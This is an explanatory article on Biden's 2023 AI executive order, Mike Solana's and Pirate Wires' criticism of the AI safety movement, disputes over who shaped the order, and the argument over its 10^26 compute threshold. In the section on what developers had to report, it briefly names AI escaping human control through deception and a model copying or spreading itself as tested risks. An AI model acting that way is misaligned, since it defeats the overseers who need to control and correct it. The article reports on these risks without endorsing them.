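# Mike Solana and Pirate Wires on Biden's 2023 executive order on AI

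## Solana, Pirate Wires and what the order required

The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required developers of the largest AI models to report to the US government on how they trained, protected and tested them. President Joe Biden signed it on 30 October 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. While it was in force, supporters who wanted the government to monitor the most powerful systems argued with critics who thought such oversight would slow American technology or shelter the biggest firms from competition. Mike Solana, founder and editor-in-chief of the media company Pirate Wires, was by then a well-known opponent of the AI safety movement, made up of researchers, funders and campaigners who believe advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and want to prevent it.

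### Solana and his publication

Solana came to the subject from publishing and marketing. He earned an English degree from Boston University in 2007 and then edited non-fiction at Penguin. While at Penguin, he acquired and developed bestsellers on technology, politics, philosophy and humour, according to *Mike Solana*, a biographical note from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation. He also wrote a science-fiction novel, *Citizen Sim*.

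Solana went from Penguin to Founders Fund, the venture capital firm Peter Thiel founded. In *Mike Solana Wants You to Commit Thought-Crimes*, an interview for the magazine Reason, Suderman (2022) described him as a vice president who ran the firm's branding and worked to attract young investors and companies. The firm's investments include Airbnb and Stripe. Solana has since become the firm's chief marketing officer, and he also organises Hereticon, its conference for ideas outside the mainstream.

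Pirate Wires began as a sideline to that job. Solana started a podcast called Problematic in March 2020 and a newsletter soon afterwards, choosing a name that reminded him of pirate radio and internet piracy. Founders Fund and Thiel put money into the newsletter, which later hired editors and reporters, grew into a website and passed 100,000 subscribers. Other outlets have variously called it conservative, libertarian and close to the Trump movement. Christopher Beam's profile of Solana for The Atlantic, which RealClearBooks shared as *The Most Opinionated Man in America* (2024), opens with a list of his opinions, including that building things is good, that the press is unduly harsh on technology companies, and that the label "misinformation" is an excuse to stifle speech. Beam also asked whether Silicon Valley money has too much influence on the publication. Solana says that it is fully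 independent, but readers should know that he draws a salary from an investor in technology companies while publishing commentary on how the government should treat them.

Pirate Wires publishes other writers besides Solana. In *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)*, a signed digest from the spring of 2023, Solana told subscribers that the site now carried "a wide range of actual reporting" in addition to his own column. The digest pointed them to staff pieces by Nick Russo on TikTok's handling of user data and by Brandon Scott Gorrell on Twitter's recommendation algorithm. It also promoted a guest essay by the novelist Kat Rosenfield and an article in which Jon Stokes, a co-founder of the technology site Ars Technica, argued that OpenAI had deliberately held back its GPT model. Readers therefore need the byline to tell whether an argument about AI on the site is Solana's, an employee's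 or an outsider's.

### What developers had to report

An executive order can impose duties on private companies only under powers that the Constitution or Congress has already given the president. The central provision of Biden's order, section 4.2, relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defence. The section gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until late January 2024, to start requiring reports under that act.

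The duty applied to companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" what the order called dual-use foundation models. Such a model had to be trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning patterns from raw material without human labels), have at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and be useful across a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform at a high level, or be easy to modify to do so, on tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the national economy or public health.

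The definition gave three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automatically finding and exploiting software flaws across many targets; and escaping human control through deception. The first two involve people misusing a tool, while the last is much closer to what the AI safety movement fears most. A model with safeguards could still meet the definition. For example, a chatbot that refused to discuss pathogens counted if the underlying model had the knowledge.

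Companies within the definition had to keep the government informed, on an ongoing basis, about three things:

- their current and planned training of such models, including how they protected the training process against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and possessed the model's weights (the trained parameters, which amount to the model itself, since anyone who copies them can run it), and what physical and digital security surrounded them;
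- how the model had performed in red-team tests, and what the company had done in response.

Red-teaming is a structured test in which people act as adversaries and try to make a system fail, by drawing out harmful or discriminatory answers, unexpected behaviour or openings for misuse. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal body that writes technical standards, had 270 days to produce guidelines for such tests. Until the institute wrote guidance on testing standards, a company had to hand over the results of any red-teaming it had already done on four dangers: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy or spread itself. Under this interim wording, a company that had run no such tests had no results to disclose.

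### The thresholds

The order defined a dual-use foundation model mostly by what the model can do, which a developer cannot measure before the model exists. Because the reports also had to cover planned training, the order used compute thresholds, which are amounts of training computation or data-centre capacity above which a legal duty applies. It told the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions and update them regularly, and it supplied interim figures to use in the meantime. The figures are measured in operations, each of which is one arithmetic step by a computer.

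| What the figure applied to | Interim threshold | Who had to report |
|---|---|---|
| Any AI model | More than 10^26 operations in training | The developer |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA | More than 10^23 operations in training | The developer |
| A group of machines in one data centre, linked at over 100 gigabits per second | A theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second | Whoever acquired, developed or possessed it |
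| A foreign customer's training run on a US cloud service | More than 10^26 operations, on a cluster of the size in the row above | The cloud provider, once Commerce had made the rules |

The first two figures are totals and the third is a speed. A cluster running at exactly 10^20 operations per second would need 10^6 seconds, or a little under twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real training never reaches the theoretical maximum, and at 40 per cent of it the same run would take about 29 days. The general model threshold and the cluster threshold therefore describe projects of roughly the same size, because a data centre just large enough to be reportable could train a reportable model in about a month.

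The threshold for biological models is a thousand times lower. The same cluster at full speed would pass it in under 17 minutes, so a specialist laboratory with far less equipment than a leading AI company could reach it. The lower threshold fits the order's emphasis on biological weapons elsewhere, but it also makes "only the largest models" a slightly imprecise description of who had to report.

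Any company, individual or organisation with a large enough computing cluster had to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power, whether or not the owner meant to train an AI model there. People separately disputed how sensible it is to regulate by counting operations.

### Foreign customers of American cloud services

A developer abroad can rent chips from an American cloud company instead of owning them. The order dealt with this separately, under different legal powers. The administration relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate foreign transactions during a national emergency, and on the emergency over malicious cyber activity that President Obama had declared in 2015.

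The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to propose regulations requiring American cloud providers to report any foreign person who used their services to train a large model that could assist in malicious cyber activity. Each report would have to include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. Providers would also have to bar foreign companies from reselling their computing capacity unless those companies gave them the same information. A second set of proposed rules, due within 180 days, would make resellers verify their customers' identities and keep records of their names, addresses, means of payment and the IP addresses they logged in from. Commerce could exempt a provider from these rules for particular resellers, accounts or customers.

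These were instructions to propose regulations, so they put no immediate duty on anyone. In *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?*, a summary for the legal site Lawfare, Dougall and Ostrowski (2024) group large developers with cloud providers as the companies the order would oblige to share information. They correctly describe what the order was working towards, but in October 2023 the developers were much closer to an enforceable duty than the cloud companies.

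### Consultations, reports and the missing licence

Section 4.6 of the order required a consultation on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, but did not restrict their publication. It cited "substantial benefits to innovation" from publishing weights and also substantial security risks, since a user with the weights can remove the safeguards. The Secretary of Commerce had 270 days to gather views from companies, academics and the public and to send the president a report with policy recommendations.

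Most of the rest of the order assigns work to federal agencies. The Treasury had 150 days to publish a report on how financial institutions should manage AI-related cybersecurity risks. The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, and the Pentagon had to commission a study of biosecurity from the National Academies. Commerce had to report on ways of labelling and detecting AI-generated material. Other passages deal with visas for AI researchers, guidance for patent examiners, health grants, the electricity grid and a pilot programme to share computing resources with academics. The order also commits to "advancing equity and civil rights" and tells agencies to promote competition, including where a few firms control key inputs. *Reactions to the Executive Order*, a round-up on the discussion forum LessWrong,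 called the order "a pile of reports" and singled out the compute threshold as the part that mattered.

The order did not require companies to get a licence to train or release a model. Two days after the signing, Axios (2023) listed licensing among the things Biden had left out, along with disclosure requirements for training data sources and model size, and judged the approach "more carrot than stick". Section 4.2 required a company to report its red-team results, but it set no standard that a model had to meet and gave the Secretary of Commerce no power to delay a release while officials reviewed the results.

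Some of the agency assignments did involve planning for firmer rules. The Homeland Security report on weapons had to include recommendations for "regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication, or use" of the models it found dangerous. Officials also had to take steps towards making AI security guidelines mandatory for critical infrastructure such as power and water. The open-weight consultation covered both regulatory and voluntary mechanisms. The government was not licensing AI in late 2023, but a critic worried about what might follow the reports could have cited these passages.

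### What Pirate Wires published about it

Pirate Wires appears to have published no article devoted to the order. Its article closest in date is Solana's long essay *OpenAI, the Complete Story*, published on 22 November 2023, 23 days after the signing. The essay covers the firing and rehiring of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

Solana's other known writing on AI from this period came before the order. In *Chaos (A Future History of Artificial Intelligence)*, he complained that nobody in the field had a coherent plan for the technology beyond building it. The spring digest attacked a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, to stop large training runs worldwide and enforce the ban with air strikes if necessary. Pirate Wires' *Against Safetyism* (17 April 2023) has an introduction that seems to be Solana's, since it discusses his earlier essays in the first person.

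In the digest, Solana wrote that he wanted "a lot more transparency from the people actually building AI". Section 4.2 of the order later required a form of transparency, but he had not asked for disclosure to the government or for legal compulsion. His remark can't be treated as a judgment of the order, which Biden signed seven months after he wrote it.

Solana also posts often on X and hosts the Pirate Wires podcast, where he discusses the week's news with Gorrell and others. Both are harder to trace than the website. The podcast had reached episode 66 by August 2024 at about one episode a week, so it was probably already running when Biden signed the order. Solana may well have mentioned the order in passing in either place that autumn.

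## Solana's case against the AI safety movement, and the claim that it shaped the order

Solana made his fullest case against the AI safety movement in the Pirate Wires essay of 22 November 2023. OpenAI's board had fired Sam Altman the previous Friday. At least 700 of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered Altman a job, and within a week he was running OpenAI again. Solana blamed effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good and that funds much of the work on AI safety.

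### The argument of the November essay

In Solana's account, effective altruism began as an approach to charity that favoured important causes other donors neglected, including unfashionable research in mathematics and the pain that shrimp feel. Its members had always talked about threats to human survival in almost sacred language, he writes, and over the years this concern displaced the others. They most feared artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Fear of a bad AI god, he says, became "a kind of obsessive faith for atheists". He calls the believers "decels", a hostile label for people who want AI slowed.

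Solana also argues that the decels are few and insular, and that members of such a group compete for status when no money is at stake. He puts Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose air-strike proposal he had attacked that spring, at the top of that status hierarchy.

OpenAI was unusually exposed to such people because a non-profit controlled the business and its directors, who held no shares, had almost none of the usual financial incentives. Solana ties two of them, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, to EA. Both advised the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, and McCauley also sat on the UK board of an EA umbrella charity. He links both women to Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz funds with his wife, Cari Tuna, and points out that Moskovitz had also invested in OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Solana concludes that the directors wanted the approval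 of other EAs and nearly destroyed the company to get it.

Solana connects EAs to government through Altman. EAs had worked in AI from early on, and Solana thinks Altman could not have built OpenAI without them. In his account, Altman therefore took no equity, accepted the non-profit board and "aggressively assumed a pro-regulation stance in Washington to appease them". Solana gives no example of this lobbying, and his essay does not mention the order.

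Some of this is sound. Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's $124 million first funding round, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). The psychological claims are much weaker, and Solana's own material counts against them. He quotes OpenAI's chief operating officer, who told staff that the firing had nothing to do with safety practices and came from a breakdown in communication. He also says the board had no economic motive, though a few paragraphs earlier he describes a competing product that one director, Adam D'Angelo, had founded. His evidence that Yudkowsky influenced the board consists of Yudkowsky's posts about the firing and a later denial, which Solana finds suspicious. Treating a denial as evidence of influence leaves Yudkowsky no obvious way to clear himself.

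Solana ended the essay less confidently than he began it. He shared Silicon Valley's anger at the board, but its unanimity bothered him, because the likely alternative had been Microsoft in sole control of a very powerful technology. He asked what that would mean for censorship, and how Microsoft's relationships with Washington and foreign regulators would affect competition. He still thought a giant corporation "wed to the whims of our government" would probably be a better owner than the Rationalists, as many people in and around EA call themselves, but he wanted to know why everyone had been cheering.

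### Two claims about capture

Critics often merge two accusations about the order. The first is that people who fear an AI catastrophe got the government to write rules to suit them. The second is that large AI companies encouraged the rules to shut out smaller rivals, which is the textbook form of regulatory capture (when regulation is bent to serve the firms or groups it was meant to restrain). Evidence for one accusation is not automatically evidence for the other, because people who sincerely fear AI may want rules that hurt every AI company, and a company may want protection from competitors without fearing AI.

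Solana's remark about Altman is an indirect version of the first accusation. In his account, believers inside the industry pressured a chief executive, who then asked Washington for regulation. The investor Bill Gurley made the second accusation about the same behaviour. In a talk that Fortune (2023) reported that September, Gurley recalled Tropos Networks, a start-up backed by his firm Benchmark, whose equipment let cities offer free wi-fi. Lobbyists for Verizon and Comcast got bills through the Pennsylvania legislature to protect those companies from it. Gurley then showed his audience a newspaper article about Altman urging the Senate to regulate AI. Solana's closing question about Microsoft and competition is close to Gurley's worry, but Solana did not allege that any company had written rules for its own benefit.

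On Pirate Wires, a guest writer, Ball, not Solana, blamed EA for part of the order. In *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, a 2024 essay against a California bill, Ball wrote that much early AI policy "bore the mark of doomer thought", and gave the order's compute thresholds as an example. ("Doomer" is a hostile label for someone who fears an AI catastrophe.) He argued that almost all the groups working on AI policy when ChatGPT appeared drew their leaders and money largely from the EA community, and that legislators listened to them because nobody else had turned up. Ball listed the big companies among the California bill's opponents, but he suspected its advocates of self-interest, since people who help to draft a law are well placed for jobs enforcing it.

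A later Pirate Wires article on what had become of 35 former Biden officials was milder. It attributed the administration's AI policy to fear of the technology, which was gradually replaced by concern about competition with China.

Other people applied the charge about AI companies to the order itself. Platformer's *Biden seeks to rein in AI*, a newsletter report on the signing, said in its subheading that AI companies had got "the guardrails they asked for". Senator Ted Cruz combined the two accusations in a September 2024 letter to the RAND Corporation, a large policy research institute. The Senate Commerce Committee (2024), where Cruz was then the senior Republican, published the letter. He argued that RAND had played an outsized part in drafting the order with Open Philanthropy's money, and that the result would protect established AI companies. He linked the two accusations by wrongly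 calling Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of those companies. Most of its money came from Moskovitz and Tuna. Moskovitz did have a stake in one AI company, Anthropic, but that is a much smaller connection than the one Cruz described.

### Money, fellows and RAND's drafts

Journalists documented a good deal of EA money in Washington around the time of the order. Ten days before Biden signed it, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models. That figure covers work in many places, most of it unrelated to the order, so evidence about people close to the drafting is more useful.

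The earliest stories appeared in October 2023, when Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) repeated the findings in Fortune's AI newsletter. The Horizon Institute for Public Service placed many of the fellows. Horizon received $2.9 million in seed money from Open Philanthropy and $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, another foundation that Moskovitz and Tuna run, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Horizon has placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats, and others at the Pentagon, the Department of Commerce and the White House.

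Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, does not screen fellows for ideology and leaves their work to the host office. Some of its fellows have published criticism of apocalyptic arguments about AI. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, still sees a conflict of interest when fellows work on policies that matter to their funders. He may be right about Congress, but congressional staff do not write executive orders, so most of the placements are weak evidence of influence on Biden's order. The Washington Examiner names no fellow who worked on it.

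The evidence about RAND is far more direct. Its president, Jason Matheny, had held senior technology posts in the Biden White House until June 2022. Politico reported in December 2023 that a senior information scientist at RAND and several colleagues had given the White House "substantial" written drafts. They were particularly involved in section 4, which contained the duty to report on large models. Matheny had told an internal meeting that October that RAND's analyses had "informed" a key executive action due the following week. Cruz added in his letter to the institute's president that the order included all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, the director of RAND's centre on technology and security, had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September. Together with the reported drafts, this match suggests real influence, although it could also have arisen because officials and RAND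 already agreed.

Open Philanthropy's grant pages confirm the $16 million in Cruz's letter, which is the sum of two grants to RAND. The first, $5.5 million in April 2023, was for Matheny to spend at his discretion, and he put it into a technology policy training programme and a research fund. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records a further $10.5 million in October, which Matheny divided among the same kinds of work, as well as RAND's graduate school and a new centre for China studies. The October grant came in the month the order was signed, too late to have paid for much of the drafting, but the April grant came early enough to have done so.

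RAND disputes the size of its role. A spokesperson told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, and RAND has described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. Matheny may well have written none of the text while his staff wrote a good deal of it. The remaining disagreement is about how much of RAND's wording the White House used, which outsiders can't settle without the drafts.

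Documents that the Washington Examiner obtained under the Freedom of Information Act show another connection. While in the White House, Matheny recruited Ben Buchanan from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology to help with AI policy. Matheny had founded the centre, and Open Philanthropy gave it $97 million between 2019 and 2021, nearly all its funding. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the government reimbursed the university every month. Buchanan says he followed all the ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

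The newspaper also warned that donors often support people who already agree with them, so such ties do not show that a donor dictated anyone's opinions. This applies to RAND too. Open Philanthropy said it made its April gift because Matheny's earlier work had impressed it. *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China*, in the socialist magazine Jacobin, shows the same suspicion on the left, but its complaint is about the 2022 chip export controls.

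### Funding, advice and lobbying

Reports on this network tend to use "influence" for funding, advice and lobbying, which the law treats differently. Open Philanthropy gave RAND funding, and RAND's drafts were advice, which think tanks of every political persuasion give to administrations. Lobbying has narrower legal meanings. Tax law limits how much lobbying a charity may do, but it counts only attempts to influence legislation, which does not include executive orders. The law on registering lobbyists does cover contacts about executive orders, but it exempts written information that an official has requested.

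Some AI safety groups were starting to lobby formally. The Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy also funds, had just registered its first federal lobbyist when Matsakis wrote in October 2023. The AI Policy Institute had met two dozen lawmakers and planned to begin formal lobbying soon. Neither fact shows that lobbyists helped shape the order. RAND's drafts are much better evidence of influence on it, even if none of that work was lobbying.

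### Bruce Reed and the rest of the order

Bruce Reed, the official in charge of the policy, came from a different background. As Biden's deputy chief of staff, he led the government-wide effort that produced both the order and leading AI companies' earlier voluntary safety commitments, according to Common Sense Media's *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI*. Reed had worked from 2015 to 2020 with Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety and privacy online. His distrust of the large technology companies had little to do with AI catastrophe. In 2020 he and the organisation's founder, Jim Steyer, published an article arguing that Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for users' posts, hurts children.

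Reed's career makes the company version of the charge harder to believe, since he was unlikely to do the industry a favour. It is weaker evidence against the claim about believers, because someone who distrusts technology companies may welcome proposals to monitor them from any source. Reed also told the Associated Press, in a report that Fortune (2023) republished, that Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone" by the technology. The president had questioned technology executives and civil society advocates at several gatherings, and his cabinet and his science advisers had each discussed AI at two meetings. Barack Obama also sent suggestions through Reed and two other senior officials, according to an NBC News report that The Blaze relayed. RAND was therefore one of many advisers to a president who was already worried.

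The order's contents support the same conclusion, since EA money does not explain why it dealt with discrimination, workers' rights and privacy as well as weapons. Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani, in *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, put its length at about 20,000 words and described it as an attempt to cover the whole range of AI's benefits and risks. Meyer (2023), in *AI is lighting a fire under the data privacy debate*, thought the headlines about safety were justified but drew attention to the privacy provisions. The administration had already published its blueprint for an AI bill of rights, which covers discrimination and privacy, in October 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

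Counting pages can mislead, however, because the binding duty on AI developers is in section 4, where RAND was most involved. Ball's claim about the compute thresholds is therefore plausible. There is much less evidence for the broader claim that the AI safety movement shaped the whole order. Even section 4, which required reports from companies, fell far short of what the movement's most alarmed members wanted. Yudkowsky, for example, had called for a worldwide halt to large training runs.

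### The investors on the other side

Opponents of regulation also had money and access. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who later complained that Biden himself would not meet them, said in a July 2024 podcast that they had met his chief of staff, his national security adviser and Gina Raimondo, the Secretary of Commerce. Masnick and Bode, who write for the technology blog Techdirt, published their remarks. The order had put Raimondo in charge of the reporting rules. Axios (2024) reported that Horowitz was in Washington about three months after the signing, speaking for start-ups in meetings with lawmakers and White House staff. Investors had also raised their objections on open-weight models in an open letter to Biden.

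Solana's employer, Founders Fund, also had a stake in the industry. TechCrunch reported in April 2023, citing an unnamed source, that it was joining other venture firms in buying shares in OpenAI. If the report was right, Founders Fund could have lost money if OpenAI's staff had left for Microsoft. Solana's essay emphasized Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic but did not mention his own employer's reported investment in OpenAI. His argument may still be correct, but readers who doubt RAND's advice because of its funding have the same reason to be careful with Solana's account of OpenAI's board.

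## Was the order overreach? The argument over compute thresholds

The only known judgment of the thresholds in Pirate Wires is part of one sentence by Ball, the guest writer who traced them to "doomer thought". He also called them "aggressive regulation of AI models", but he was writing about a California bill and gave no argument about the order. In *California's Controversial AI Bill*, a July 2024 Pirate Wires guide, Friedman wrote that the order subjected models above 10^26 operations to "regulation by the Secretary of Commerce". She did not judge it, and "regulation" was a strong word for a reporting requirement. Allied critics outside Pirate Wires made the detailed case that the order was overreach, and Solana is not on record as endorsing their case.

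Steven Sinofsky, who once ran Microsoft's Windows division, made that case at length in *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*, an essay from the week of the signing. He asked readers to imagine that officials in the 1970s had feared fast calculators and capped the speed of microprocessors, or had let IBM help write size limits for everyone else's databases. He argued that governments then regulated problems they knew about, whereas Biden was trying to prevent problems that did not exist yet. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the order did not cap anything. A closer equivalent would have been requiring makers of the fastest chips to tell the government what they were building. Some of Sinofsky's narrower objections are stronger.

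### The number 10^26

Sinofsky objected on technical grounds that the order hard-coded a number. He wrote that programmers know such limits become outdated, and imagined an early regulator capping spreadsheets at 255 rows when that figure only reflected the chips of the day. He had no idea where the order's 10^26 threshold came from, and guessed that established companies had proposed a number that would not constrain them. Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order*, a law firm's note to clients, reports a more ordinary explanation from an official, who said the administration wanted a threshold that would exclude existing models but cover the next generation.

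By a standard estimate, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, two to run the model and four to calculate how to correct it. The largest version of Llama 2, an open-weight model that Meta had released in July 2023, had 70 billion parameters and learned from 2 trillion tokens, so it needed about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 operations. That is 1/119 of the order's threshold of 10^26. A cluster just large enough to be reportable could, at its theoretical maximum, have trained Llama 2 in 2 hours and 20 minutes, while a run of 10^26 operations would have taken 11.6 days. The day after the signing, Narayanan and colleagues wrote that every open model so far fell well below the threshold.

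The gap narrowed quickly. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion training tokens. The same formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and the threshold is only 2.6 times higher. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI models, finds that training computation for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a 119-fold gap closes in about three years, so Sinofsky was right that the threshold would become outdated.

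Critics feared that a fixed threshold would cover more and more ordinary models as computing got cheaper. Some supporters replied that training methods were also improving, so a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2026 would be more capable, and perhaps more dangerous, than one trained with the same number in 2023. If they were right, it was not obvious that officials should keep raising the threshold.

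Narayanan and colleagues doubted that any preset criterion could predict how risky a particular model would be. For example, someone could cheaply retrain an open model to behave very differently without having to register the new version. They also thought that a burdensome requirement would encourage some developers to stay just under the threshold. But they saw some value in the reports taken together, which could help the government better understand the risks across the industry.

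### Which models crossed it

In July 2024, Friedman wrote that no model had reached 10^26 operations, that Google's Gemini Ultra had come closest at about half that, and that several would probably get there within a year or so. Her prediction can be checked against the table, which gives estimates for some of the best-known models. The figure for GPT-3 comes from Morrison Foerster's comparison, and the others are from a list Epoch AI compiled in mid-2025.

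| Model | Year | Estimated training operations | Share of the 10^26 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 0.3% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21% |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 50% |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) | 150% |
| Grok-3 | 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 460% |

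Epoch AI also estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, was trained with about 5 × 10^26 operations. Two models were therefore clearly above the threshold within a year of Friedman's article, and a third may have been, so she was roughly right.

xAI's Grok-3 was the first known model to cross the order's compute threshold, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). xAI released it in February 2025, the month after Trump revoked the order. Going by release dates, no known model crossed the threshold while the order was in force.

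But the duty applied to training, which comes before release. For Grok-3's training to have passed 10^26 operations only after the revocation, xAI would have had to carry out the other 3.6 × 10^26 in under six weeks. To do that, a cluster running at 40 per cent of its theoretical maximum would have had to be about 2.7 times the size at which the order required an owner to report it. Grok-3's training therefore probably passed the threshold while the duty still applied. It is not public whether xAI told the Department of Commerce.

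The number of models above the order's threshold since then is uncertain because many developers do not disclose enough to calculate it. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected about 30 by the start of 2027, with a low scenario of 10 and a high scenario of 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. These projections cover only notable models that companies have announced. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concluded that regulators who use such thresholds will have to raise them or cope with a large number of models. This supports the critics' prediction about fixed numbers, although Biden's order required Commerce to update the figure regularly.

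### From reports to licences

Many critics worried less about the reports than about what might come after them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought agencies could gradually turn voluntary guidelines into "a sort of back-door regulatory regime" (quoted in Reason, 2023), and that inaction in Congress would make this easier. Narayanan and colleagues thought the order was good news for openness on balance, but accepted that the register might lead to licensing or legal liability. Some people worried about AI catastrophe valued the order for a similar reason. It had put terms such as "model weights" and compute thresholds into official use, where later rules could build on them.

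Supporters reasonably replied that if the possibility of later rules is enough to condemn a reporting requirement, a government can never collect information about a new technology. They saw the order as mostly a list of reports for agencies to write, plus light paperwork for a few very large companies. The critics' best answer was that Commerce could change the threshold without asking Congress. Ball pointed out that the Center for AI Safety had proposed strict rules for models trained with more than 10^23 operations. Llama 2 used more than eight times that many. Epoch AI counted at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 in May 2025, when only one or two had passed 10^26.

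Officials did not lower the threshold while the order was in force. In January 2024 the White House announced that agencies had completed all the actions due within 90 days, including the one under the Defense Production Act, as the law firm Mintz (2024) reported. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security then ran a pilot survey of AI developers. In September 2024 it proposed a permanent rule that would have required quarterly reports. The proposal kept the 10^26 threshold and slightly narrowed the definition of a reportable cluster by raising the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. It did not require developers to obtain a licence. The bureau had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order, so quarterly reporting never began.

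Other rule-makers did adopt the number. The California bill that Friedman described, SB 1047, applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. It would have made developers test them, build in a way to shut them down and send the state annual compliance reports under penalty of perjury. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In January 2025, days before Biden left office, Commerce issued the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export rules that used 10^26 operations to identify "controlled models". Companies would have needed a licence to export such models' unpublished weights. The legal study *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that courts could also treat training computation as a sign that a developer should have foreseen harm.

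The export framework is the best evidence for the critics' fear, because within 15 months it used a figure introduced for reporting to decide who needed a licence. Still, the licences covered only exports and were based on a different law, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework. The critics' larger prediction was that reporting would lead to licences for training or releasing models at home, but the order was revoked before this could be tested.

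### A law from the Korean War

Some critics also objected to Biden's use of the Defense Production Act, which dates from the start of the Korean War. Among other things, the Act lets the president collect information from companies about industry's ability to support national defence, and Commerce had long used this power to survey military suppliers. The order went well beyond a typical survey by requiring companies to report continually on the training and testing of commercial software. Morrison Foerster noted that executive orders usually instruct officials, and that this one was unusual in also placing obligations directly on companies.

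Sinofsky objected to governing technology by executive order at all. He argued that officials writing such an order ask what they can regulate under existing powers, when they should ask what needs regulating. They also work without the public debate that surrounds a bill, and opponents can challenge only the president's authority in court, not the wisdom of the policy.

Presidents have used the Defense Production Act in peacetime for purposes unrelated to weapons, so calling it a "wartime statute" is slightly misleading. Trump invoked it for ventilators in 2020 and Biden for infant formula in 2022. In *Executive Orders on AI*, a policy brief for the free-market Mercatus Center, Mehra (2025) asked how a president could lawfully apply the act to AI. This is a narrower challenge than saying the act has no place in AI policy. No court ruled on the question before the order was revoked.

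Sinofsky's objection to executive orders was stronger than the objection to the statute. He warned that new presidents tend to cancel their predecessors' orders, which makes it hard for companies to plan, and Trump cancelled this one on his first day back in office.

### Small firms and open-weight models

Regulation is usually expected to favour large firms because compliance has fixed costs, which a company with a thousand lawyers can bear more easily than a start-up with none. Sinofsky counted 29 senior officials with a role in the order and argued that only the biggest companies could deal with so many departments. But the order told most of those officials to write reports or guidance, and model developers had to report only to Commerce.

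Supporters replied that reporting cost very little compared with a training run that large. A rough calculation supports them. An Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for training at the time, performs at most about 10^15 operations per second. At 40 per cent of that speed, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost nearly $140 million at $2 an hour. Spending another $1 million on reporting would add less than 1 per cent. That share would rise to about 7 per cent if computing became ten times cheaper and the threshold stayed the same, so the reply gets weaker with time. In its 2024 proposal, though, the Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, all of them well resourced. xAI, the first company known to have crossed 10^26 operations, was less than two years old when it released Grok-3, but it was already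 very rich.

The critics worried most about the order's effect on open-weight models. Shortly before the signing, Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist, accused large companies of spreading fear of human extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI. Platformer reported his remarks along with similar ones from Yann LeCun, then chief scientist at Meta, who accused OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind of attempting regulatory capture. Meta had an interest too, since it published the weights of its models.

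A few days after the signing, Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, publicised an open letter to Biden warning that the order could restrict open-source AI. Sinofsky, who recommended the letter to his readers, feared that developers would have to defend published models in court as free speech, as programmers had once done with encryption. He also thought it a "safe bet" that agencies would respond to the order's deadlines by proposing to curtail private use of AI.

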